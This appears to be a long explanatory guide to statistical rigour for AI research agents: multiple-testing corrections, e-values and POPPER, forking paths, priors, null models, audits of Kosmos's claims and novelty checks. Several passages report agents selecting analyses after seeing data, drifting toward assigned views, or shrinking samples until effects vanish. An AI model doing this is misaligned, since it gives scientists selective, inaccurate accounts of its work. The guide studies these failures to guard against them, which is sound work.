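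The earlier estimate of about eight false positives per Kosmos run assumed one test in each of its 166 analysis tasks. Under that assumption, the chance of a run with no false positives is about 1 in 5,000, and a single task can contain many tests. In the heart study, Kosmos corrected for about 1,420 tests by dividing 0.05 by that number, which gave a threshold of 3.52 × 10⁻⁵. Without the correction, about 71 tests would have passed by chance if there were no real effects. Kosmos handled this well, but correcting within one task doesn't account for the tests in the other 165.

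Even a perfect log misses the tests that an agent would have run if the data had looked different. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent studying how a minimum wage affects employment sees that the effect looks larger for teenagers than for adults, so it tests only teenagers. The log contains one test, but if the agent would have picked adults had their effect looked larger, the chance of a false positive is nearly 10% instead of 5%. The agents' own corrections also did not make their results reliable in the simulations, because they corrected for a list of tests that itself depended on the data.

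### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false positive, so it becomes very strict as the number grows. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of false results among those an analyst reports as discoveries. To apply it at 5%, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give the one at rank k a limit of

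k × 0.05 / m

where m is the number of tests. Find the highest rank with a p-value within its limit, then keep that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here are ten tests:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.030 | No |
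| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No |

Six results pass the ordinary 0.05 threshold, but only three survive. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.005, and only one would survive.

An incomplete log undoes this. Suppose the agent records only its six significant results. The limits rise, and all six survive. This always happens, because the last limit is 0.05 however many tests there are, so the procedure approves every result in a list that contains only p-values below 0.05. If the agent ran more tests than these ten, and the extra ones all had p-values above 0.05, the number of survivors falls:

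| Tests in the log | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 6 (significant results only) | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 166 | 0 |

The procedure guarantees the 5% rate when the tests are independent and when they overlap in certain ways. An agent's tests often overlap because they reuse the same people and measurements. A version that works for any kind of overlap divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. With ten tests, the divisor is about 2.9, and only the result with a p-value of 0.001 would pass.

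Results that survive the correction can still be trivial. The large imaginary study, with its p-value of 0.0016, would come second in this list and survive easily. Because the agent picked the surviving results from many, it should widen their confidence intervals before comparing them with the smallest effect of interest. When three of ten results survive, the standard adjustment replaces 95% intervals with 98.5% intervals, which are about 24% wider.

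### Testing as the run goes on

An agent can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only when it has all the p-values. During a run, it decides what to do next based on the results so far. If it stops as soon as the evidence looks good, ordinary p-values will overstate that evidence, a problem that e-values avoid.

An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, however the gambler chooses the next bet or decides when to stop, and the chance of ever turning one pound into ten is at most 10%. An agent can therefore multiply the e-values from successive tests and reject the null hypothesis when the product reaches 10, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. For a 5% rate, the product has to reach 20.

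Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into a system called POPPER. One agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and another runs it and reports a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 1/(2√p). The hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signal that immune cells use:

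| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

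The total passed 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The third test produced no p-value, and the published final total of 30.78 implies that POPPER treated it as a p-value of 1. Each failed test halves the total, so unsuccessful attempts automatically count against the hypothesis.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. The agent must not use a dataset's contents to design a test that uses it, so POPPER gives its designer only the names and descriptions of tables and columns. The decision to stop can depend only on results the agent already has.

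Huang and colleagues measured false positives on datasets with shuffled columns, where no hypothesis could be true. The target was 10%:

| | DiscoveryBench (six fields) | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER, false positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without relevance check, false positives | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values, false positives | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
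| POPPER, true hypotheses accepted | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The relevance check discards tests that don't follow from the hypothesis. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early.

These error rates are good, but shuffled data are an easy case because nothing in them is related to anything else. In real data, ZAP70's activity could follow that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues because some tissues contain more immune cells. The second test could then succeed even if ZAP70 regulated nothing, which would break the first condition. Huang and colleagues found this kind of fault in 17% of the failures they analysed, and misread p-values in 36%. The main results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 task was 78%. Newer models may do better.

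POPPER also controls errors separately for each hypothesis, so an agent that checks 40 false hypotheses at the 10% level can still accept four of them. Online methods set a threshold for each hypothesis as it arrives. One such method, LORD, adjusts the threshold according to recent discoveries. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* presents a system that applies LORD to an agent's tests, with a computer-checked proof that it controls the false discovery rate under four stated conditions.

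### One p-value in the diabetes run

The diabetes run shows how much the number of tests can matter. Kosmos centered its explanation of a protective genetic variant on the regulator protein ATF3 after one significant result (p = 0.042), which was based on two of the five nearby genes. It had searched several databases covering many regulators, then kept only the results for 12 whose binding sites the variant was predicted to disrupt.

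With 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The Bonferroni correction turns 0.042 into 0.50. The 46% figure is rough, because using several databases adds more tests, though they overlap, and tests on just five genes can produce only a few distinct p-values. The result fails even if we count only ATF3's two matches. The other match had a p-value of 0.31, and with two tests the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the smaller p-value would be 0.025, which 0.042 exceeds.

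Another problem with the match is that the ATF3 entry came from GM12878, a line of blood cells, while Kosmos's explanation was about pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin.

Mitchener and colleagues found independent evidence for a different part of the claim. Data from the pancreas place the variant in a stretch of DNA that probably regulates two of the five genes, SSR1 and RREB1. In a genome-wide analysis, SSR1 was the only gene in the region whose predicted activity was significantly associated with diabetes (z = −7.2), and the association was strong enough to survive correction for 20,000 genes. Earlier experiments in cells and animals had also linked SSR1 to insulin levels. So the variant may well act through SSR1, but none of this evidence concerns ATF3. Kosmos should have reported SSR1 as a promising candidate and left ATF3 in the log as one of many regulators it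 had checked.

### Running the analysis many ways

Agents make it easy to find out how much a result depends on the choices behind it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this on the question of whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They gave agents a view for or against immigration, or no view, and had each one run ten rounds of ten analyses. Software logged every analysis.

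The agents with opposing views began with nearly identical results. Their results drifted apart over the ten rounds, and the gap widened further when each agent picked one analysis to report. Reading the final reports would not have exposed this. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the reported analyses, and a panel of three human experts passed 78% of a sample by majority vote.

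After review, 4,392 analyses of the immigration question remained. The middle 95% had z values from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, so a single interval left out most of the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues use this collection to calculate an m-value for any reported result t:

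m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below t, share at or above t)

A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if the same analysis were repeated on new data, while an m-value measures how unusual it would be among other reasonable analyses of the same data. The method for estimating m-values, called the Agentic Bootstrap, cost about $100 for this question. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked typical analyses. Among the statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. One of these had a z of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were as strongly negative.

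Miao and colleagues see these figures as a sign of selective reporting. This is reasonable, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and an analysis can be unusual because it is better than the rest. If most agents make the same mistake, the wrong answer will have a high m-value. Rebuilding the collection with a different agent gave the same classification for 93% of the human results, but two agents can share a mistake. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why someone chose that analysis, but it doesn't prove selective reporting.

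Gunsilius and colleagues use their reruns on random subsamples to correct the p-value itself. Let λ be the rate at which the agent picks its original analysis in subsamples where the result looks favourable, divided by its overall rate of picking it. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value as small as p, given that the agent picked the analysis, is

λ × p

With a λ of 2.4, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. It accounts for tests the agent would have run on different data, which a log doesn't record. But it requires many reruns, and it fails if the scientist changed the prompt after seeing results, because rerunning the agent doesn't reproduce the scientist's decisions.

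### When a language model does the measuring

Agents sometimes create their own data by having a language model label text, for example by sorting patients' comments into positive and negative. Every change to the prompt gives a new dataset and another chance of a significant result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Someone choosing among those models and a few prompt wordings could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Even without deliberate selection, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. The log should therefore include every prompt and model the agent tried for labelling.

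Registering the prompt in advance helps little if the researcher has already tried it on the model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible model families. The researcher then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so the prompt can't have been tuned to that model.

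Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, on two tasks with no effect to find. In one task, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. They counted a combination as hacked if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. The next model failed to repeat the false result in 32 of 44 cases. On the other task, spotting AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, it failed to do so in 17 of 23. In the preregistered part of the study, it failed in six of seven.

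The 53% cut-off is low enough that a fair coin flipped 100 times would reach it about 31% of the time. If the next model's errors were unrelated to the last one's, about 69% of the hacks would therefore disappear, which is close to the observed 73%. A new model thus seems to work much like a fresh sample, as the method requires. Testing with a new model detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement with the old one. Someone who registered a study on a random day would have waited two weeks on average for the next release. If the agent is analysing existing measurements that no language model produced, a new model doesn't provide a fresh sample, and the scientist needs held-out data instead.

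## Judging whether a finding is plausible

A significant result isn't enough to make a claim probably true, even if the agent planned the test in advance and counted every attempt. The claim's probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test and on whether something else could have produced the result.

### How the prior changes what a significant result means

The prior is the probability that a claim is true, judged before anyone sees the data. In the first section's example, where 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were correct, the prior was 10% and 36% of the significant results were false. The probability that a significant result is true is the remaining share:

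power × prior / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, testing 1,000 claims gives:

| Prior | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Probability that a significant result is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Low statistical power also makes a significant finding less likely to be true. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* calculates that with 30% power, which is common in neuroscience, this probability drops from 64% to 40%.

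The same formula is simpler in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A significant result multiplies the odds by power divided by the threshold, which is 16 here. A very unlikely claim remains unlikely even after that increase. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, imagines a search through 100,000 genetic variants, of which ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that barely passes the 0.05 threshold has only about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

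Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the share of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers report as findings. If that share is 10%, the 64% in the table falls to 39%. An agent that picks its analysis after seeing the results creates this kind of bias.

The formula treats all p-values below the threshold alike. Goodman and Greenland (2007) object in a reply that Ioannidis's model severely understates the evidence that studies can provide. Their objection has merit for strong results. With a 10% prior and the same study design, a result with a p-value below 0.001 would be true 97% of the time. But a p-value just under 0.05 is weaker evidence than the table suggests. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* calculates that, with a sample size of 16, the prior would have to be 87% for such a result to have a 95% chance of being true. This implies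 that the result multiplies the odds by about 3 rather than 16, so a claim with a 10% prior would have about a one in four chance of being true.

### Where a prior can come from

The best source for a prior is a record of how similar claims turned out. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Those links had already passed at least one test, so the prior for an untested link of this kind should be lower than 6 in 166. Some evidence raises a prior. For example, *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely as others to get from the first human trials to the market.

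Without a track record, a scientist can estimate how plausible a finding is by counting the candidates. If an agent considers 12 regulator proteins and probably only one matters, each has about an 8% chance of being that one before any data are examined.

An agent can also ask a language model for a probability, but models are better at ranking claims than at estimating how likely each one is. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in one type of cancer cell, along with up to 16 related results. Half the hypotheses were true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about three times in four. Yet their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, mainly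 because they were too low. The models also changed their probabilities more with each new result than the outcomes justified.

Igoe and colleagues fixed much of this by training a smaller model on known outcomes. When they trained it on two fields and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The probabilities may have stayed at the right level only because half the hypotheses were true in every field.

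An earlier test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), gave worse results. It asked models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and they were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. Human experts were also right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while notes the models wrote themselves often lowered it. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have overtaken. Predicting an outcome in detail is also harder than judging a yes-or-no hypothesis. For now, it makes sense to use a model to rank claims and to estimate their probabilities from track records and counts.

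### Recording the prior before the data

An agent that has seen a result can usually find a mechanism to explain it. For example, Claude Code gave reasons why patterns in Kucharski's random numbers mattered. If the agent writes down its prior before seeing the result, such an explanation can't raise that prior.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically records a language model's beliefs. It asks the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them, and estimates its belief from the share of "true" answers. A result counts as surprising if seeing it moves the average belief across 50%. Experts also found about two-thirds of these results surprising.

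AutoDiscovery looks for surprising results because they may be discoveries. But a surprising result is also more likely to be false than an expected one with the same p-value, so an agent should check its surprises first. It should also record a new prior before each test, so that it doesn't treat a result as surprising when earlier findings already implied it. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AutoDiscovery can make this mistake because its priors stay fixed during a run.

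The agent that analyses the data shouldn't know the prior, because it may steer the analysis towards that prior. When Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing views on immigration, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views. The scientist or a separate agent can record the prior instead.

### The objection that priors are guesses

Nobody can measure the prior of a new claim, and two experts' estimates may differ by a factor of ten. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* describes one response, which is to work backwards. The scientist chooses an acceptable risk of a false positive, calculates the prior needed for it, and asks whether anyone could reasonably believe that prior. In the diabetes run, the p-value for the regulator ATF3 was 0.042. By the calculation above, a 5% risk would require being nearly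 87% sure of ATF3 before the analysis, when it was one of 12 candidates. The exact figure depends on the test, but no reasonable version of the calculation would justify confidence in ATF3.

An agent that discards every claim whose prior falls below some cut-off will miss true surprises, so it should use the prior to decide how much confirmation a claim needs. With 80% power, one significant result raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to 14%, a second independent one raises it to 72%, and a third to 98%. Moonesinghe and colleagues also find that a replicated finding is more likely to be true. If the same bias affects all three studies, however, the second and third results add much less.

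The formula also divides claims into true and false, but real effects come in all sizes. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* re-examines Ioannidis's conclusion for this reason. A practical fix is to set the prior for the claim that the effect is larger than the smallest effect of interest.

### Null models that fit the claim

A relationship that isn't due to chance can still fail to support the claim made about it. In many datasets, almost every variable is related to almost every other, so a significant result shows only that the claimed factor is related to the outcome, as most other factors are.

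In breast cancer research, for example, many studies had argued that a biological process drives the disease because its gene signature predicted survival. A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined activity researchers use as a marker, often to predict how long patients will live. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this reasoning on data from 295 patients. Signatures of laughter after a meal, social defeat in mice and the location of skin cells all significantly predicted survival. So did 77% of signatures made from randomly chosen genes, and 30% of the random signatures had p-values below 0.00001.

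Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random ones of the same size. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random, and 11 were worse than the typical random signature. The main reason was that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of more than half the genes measured rises or falls with the rate of cell division. Adjusting for that rate removed most of the link between the signatures and survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough, because the activity of so many other genes also varies with the rate.

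A gene signature that predicts survival can still be useful to doctors, whatever the reason it works. The fact that random signatures also predict survival undermines only the argument that the process behind a signature drives the disease. To test that argument, the null hypothesis should be that the signature predicts survival no better than random genes do.

A null model makes this comparison. To build one, an agent keeps everything about the analysis the same except the part that the claim says is special:

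1. Replace that part at random. For a 12-gene signature, draw 12 other genes from the same dataset.
2. Calculate the same statistic in the same way, and repeat thousands of times.
3. Report the share of random versions that do at least as well as the real one. This share is the empirical p-value.

Agents can write such comparisons themselves. In one test by POPPER, Huang and colleagues' hypothesis-checking system, an agent compared the region around a gene with 500 randomly placed regions of the same length to see whether the gene's region contained unusually many variants linked to immune traits.

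The null model should also repeat any selection that produced the claim. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* presents a 36-gene signature picked from 225 candidates. To test it, the study drew more than 5 million random sets of 225 genes and put each through the same procedure. Only 1,138 of the resulting signatures predicted survival in all three validation groups, and none did in a fourth group. Random signatures were much less successful here than in breast cancer, though the test was also stricter. An agent therefore can't reuse a null distribution from another disease.

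*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues ignored the direction of each effect and tested the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients. Requiring effects in the right direction across several groups removes many chance results. But when Venet and colleagues repeated their broader comparison in a second group, at most 31% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. Cell division affects survival in a new group of patients too, so testing one doesn't remove its influence.

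### An audit of Kosmos in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used null models to check three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public datasets. One hypothesis concerned two genes, so they tested four claims.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random versions that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
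| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
| | | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

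Nusrat and Nusrat call the p53 claim false, but the data are too weak to show that. Four cell lines can appear in only 24 orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. The random gene sets gave almost exactly the results expected from random orderings. Even a perfect correlation would have had a p-value of 0.08, so this dataset could never have supported the claim at the 0.05 threshold. Kosmos should have checked this before presenting the claim as a discovery.

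OGT did no better than an ordinary gene. CDO1 did much better, and Nusrat and Nusrat count it as Kosmos's one well-supported discovery, made more interesting because CDO1 isn't a gene that radiation researchers usually consider. But the audit used the same data as Kosmos. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes matched or beat CDO1, so a result this good is unsurprising if Kosmos searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation. The evidence is much better if Kosmos first chose CDO1 from the literature. The correlation is also imprecise, since with 16 cell lines its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. CDO1 is a good candidate for a new experiment.

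The 12-gene signature passed an ordinary significance test (p = 0.007). Its hazard ratio was 2.46, meaning that the rate of recurrence was about two and a half times as high for each one-unit rise in the signature's score. But more than a third of the random signatures had hazard ratios at least as far from 1, so by this measure the signature was not distinctive. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that it mostly reflects cell division.

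Concordance gives a different result. It is the share of pairs of patients that the score puts in the right order, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The signature's concordance was 0.613, higher than that of about 98% of the random signatures. This is probably the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio per unit depends on how widely the scores vary. A signature with a narrow range of scores can have a large ratio and still predict poorly. The audit describes averaging the genes' activity but doesn't mention putting the scores on a common scale. Nusrat and Nusrat reasonably classed the result as uncertain. Adjusting for cell division, as Venet and colleagues did, would be a useful next test.

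Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, but the audit shows that a comparison simple enough to run on every claim can distinguish a gene like CDO1 from one like OGT.

### Listing rival explanations

A factor can beat random genes without causing anything. Before accepting a causal claim, the agent should list the other ways the same pattern could arise and, for each one, an analysis that could detect it. The examples below come from the simulated medical records in DrugTargetWorld, where Margolis and colleagues planted misleading proteins among real causes of heart disease.

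| Rival explanation | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Being overweight raises both a protein and the severity of disease | Compare people of similar weight |
| Reverse causation | The disease raises the protein | See whether the protein was high before the disease began |
| Selection | The disease and the protein each make people more likely to have a heart scan, which creates a link among those scanned | Repeat the analysis with everyone |
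| Batch effect | Scanners at different sites give different readings, and the sites serve different populations | Compare people within each site |

Giving an agent a list of rival explanations isn't enough. Margolis and colleagues told nine agents that confounding, reverse causation, selection, measurement faults and genes with several effects could mislead them. The agents then analysed 20 simulated populations of 54,000 people, each with 2,941 proteins. The two best, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found 64% of the true causes on average, but no agent reliably identified the misleading proteins. The proteins had code names, so the agents couldn't use published knowledge as they could in real research. Even so, an agent should have to check each rival explanation and report the result, because it can easily acknowledge a general warning in the prompt and then ignore it.

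### Running the analysis most likely to refute the claim

The most useful check is one where the claim and the strongest alternative explanation predict different results. For example, the genes that CDO1 supposedly helps to activate are more typical of basal-like breast cancers, one of the main subtypes. These cancers may have more CDO1 and also respond differently to radiation. If so, the correlation between CDO1 and radiation response should mostly disappear when the agent looks only at basal-like cell lines.

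Suppose the correlation has an 80% chance of surviving that check if the claim is right and a 10% chance if the subtype explains the correlation. If it survives, the odds of the claim against its rival rise eightfold. Another test on all 16 cell lines, which should succeed under either explanation, would leave the odds unchanged however small its p-value. A set of 16 may include too few basal-like lines for a firm answer, in which case the agent would need more of them.

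Agents often choose weak tests. Huang and colleagues found that ineffective designs caused 28% of the POPPER failures they analysed. Agents may choose better if they calculate which test is best instead of giving an opinion. Igoe and colleagues had models choose which of 16 experiments to look at first. When models simply named a choice, the best one gained an average of 0.062 bits of information, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Another method estimated how each possible result would change the probability of the hypothesis, then picked the experiment with the largest expected gain. It gained an average of 0.155 bits, but it relied on a specially trained model and did no better than the leading models on one of the three kinds of data.

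*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that, in research with agents, every claim based on existing data should come with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but an agent can both produce an analysis and try to refute it with almost no effort.

To show the danger, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded. On a 27-point scale of symptoms, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase in vitamin D (p = 0.855).

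Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate, so calling them conflicting is close to dichotomous reading. Both results also point to a tiny effect, since even an extra 50 nanomoles per litre would be associated with a difference of less than a quarter of a point. The agents' different approaches came from their prompts. The first was instructed to use the survey's weights and adjust for many factors, and the second to ignore the weights and adjust for few. Each was also instructed to try another analysis if its first result came out wrong.

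The second agent's success also calls for caution, because an agent told to refute a claim can shrink the sample or switch methods until the effect is no longer significant. To prevent this, the scientist should specify the refuting analysis and its expected result in advance, and make sure the analysis has enough data to detect an effect of the claimed size. The new result casts serious doubt on the claim only if its confidence interval excludes that size.

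### When only a new experiment will do

Fa and Culjak mainly argue that an agent analysing existing data cannot test its findings the way a coding agent can test its code, by running it. Trying more methods tends to produce more plausible explanations without ruling any out. They note that even POPPER, which tries to falsify hypotheses, has so far worked only with stored data. They would treat an agent's claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

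This is too strict for descriptive claims, which a second dataset can often confirm, but it is right for many claims about causes. DrugTargetWorld contains pairs of proteins that no analysis of the released data can tell apart. In some pairs, for example, the same genetic variant controls both proteins but only one causes disease. For each pair, an agent can earn 25 points by naming the cause after testing that protein in a simulated experiment. Saying that the data can't separate the two earns up to 17.5 points, and naming one without an experiment earns nothing.

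Few agents can run the experiment that would decide between two explanations. *Autonomous Research Agents*, which mainly surveys systems for computational research, found only one system whose own work cycle included an independently validated check against the outside world, and that system predates language-model agents. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to close this gap. In the meantime, an agent that can't tell which explanation is right should report both and describe the experiment that would settle it.

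## Judging novelty and importance

A claim can be large, well tested and plausible and still not be worth reporting, because specialists already know it or because nothing depends on it. The word "interesting" covers three properties that an agent should judge separately: whether a finding is new to the literature, whether it would surprise an informed reader, and whether it would have consequences if true. Each can occur without the others:

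- The average weight of the acorns in one city park last autumn is probably new to the literature, but it would surprise nobody and change nothing.
- A beetle with one more pair of chromosomes than its close relatives would surprise a specialist who had missed the 1950s paper describing it. It isn't new, and nothing may depend on it.
- The finding that measles vaccine prevents deaths has enormous consequences, but doctors have known it for decades and expect every new study to confirm it.

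### Searching for earlier work

A search for the claim in the agent's own words is rarely enough, because earlier papers may use different terms or report something that implies the claim. Take one of Kosmos's discoveries. In mice, Kosmos found that certain ageing neurons have less active genes for flippases, proteins that keep a fat called phosphatidylserine on the inner side of the cell membrane. When the fat appears on the outside, it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos proposed that this makes the neurons vulnerable. A thorough check would go like this:

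1. Search for the claim itself, using flippases, ageing and the entorhinal cortex, the part of the brain that contains these neurons.
2. Search for synonyms. Biochemists also call flippases P4-ATPases, and some papers name only individual genes.
3. Search for implications. If the claim is true, old neurons should have more phosphatidylserine on the outside, and someone may have reported that without measuring flippases.
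4. List the five or ten closest papers, with what each already reports and what the new claim would add.
5. Have an expert read those papers and decide.

Part of the flippase claim is old. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that biologists already knew about the phosphatidylserine signal, and they cite work linking it to a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. They present the loss of flippases in these particular neurons as new. Of the seven discoveries they highlight, this is the only one they describe as a finding no human researcher had made before. Of the others, three reproduced existing findings, two added support for existing ones, and one was a new method of analysis.

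A yes-or-no verdict can't express partial novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a five-point scale. An idea scores 1 if every aspect exists in earlier work, 3 if it combines known approaches in a new way or applies them somewhere new, and 5 if it is absent from earlier work and might open up new directions. The flippase claim would probably score 3 or 4. But the top score mixes novelty with importance, and so do the benchmark's ratings, which came from conference reviewers who scored "novelty and significance" together. An agent should record novelty and importance separately.

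### Overlap that automatic checks miss

Some research agents check their ideas against the literature, but the checks miss a lot. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 language-technology researchers 50 proposals and papers written by AI systems and told them to look for earlier work that the documents might have copied. In 12 cases (24%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 37%), the researchers found earlier papers that contained all or much of the method, and the earlier papers' authors agreed. The share rises to 36% when cases where those authors could not be reached are included. The system that wrote most of the documents has its own check for overlap, which discards only about 1% of its proposals.

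One proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and the rest of the proposal's method matched the paper step by step. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match. Gupta and Pruthi think this was because that study had asked them to rate novelty, not to look for a source. It is therefore better to ask experts where an idea has already been done than whether it is new.

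People told to expect copying may overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the similarity score by two points or more. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI systems repeat earlier work more often than people do.

To see where automatic checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

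| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Models recognised most copied proposals when they were given the original, so finding the original was the harder part. Neither the academic search system OpenScholar nor the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught any of the copies in a sample of 36 proposals. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often the models would wrongly flag original work. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may search better.

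The problem has persisted since those models, though. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a paper on The AI Scientist, acknowledges that the system can write up an idea without noticing that someone has already explored it. Human researchers have more chances to find out, because they discuss their work with colleagues. The paper also describes a case in which the system had an idea first, and a human team later won acclaim for pursuing it.

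### Language models as judges of novelty

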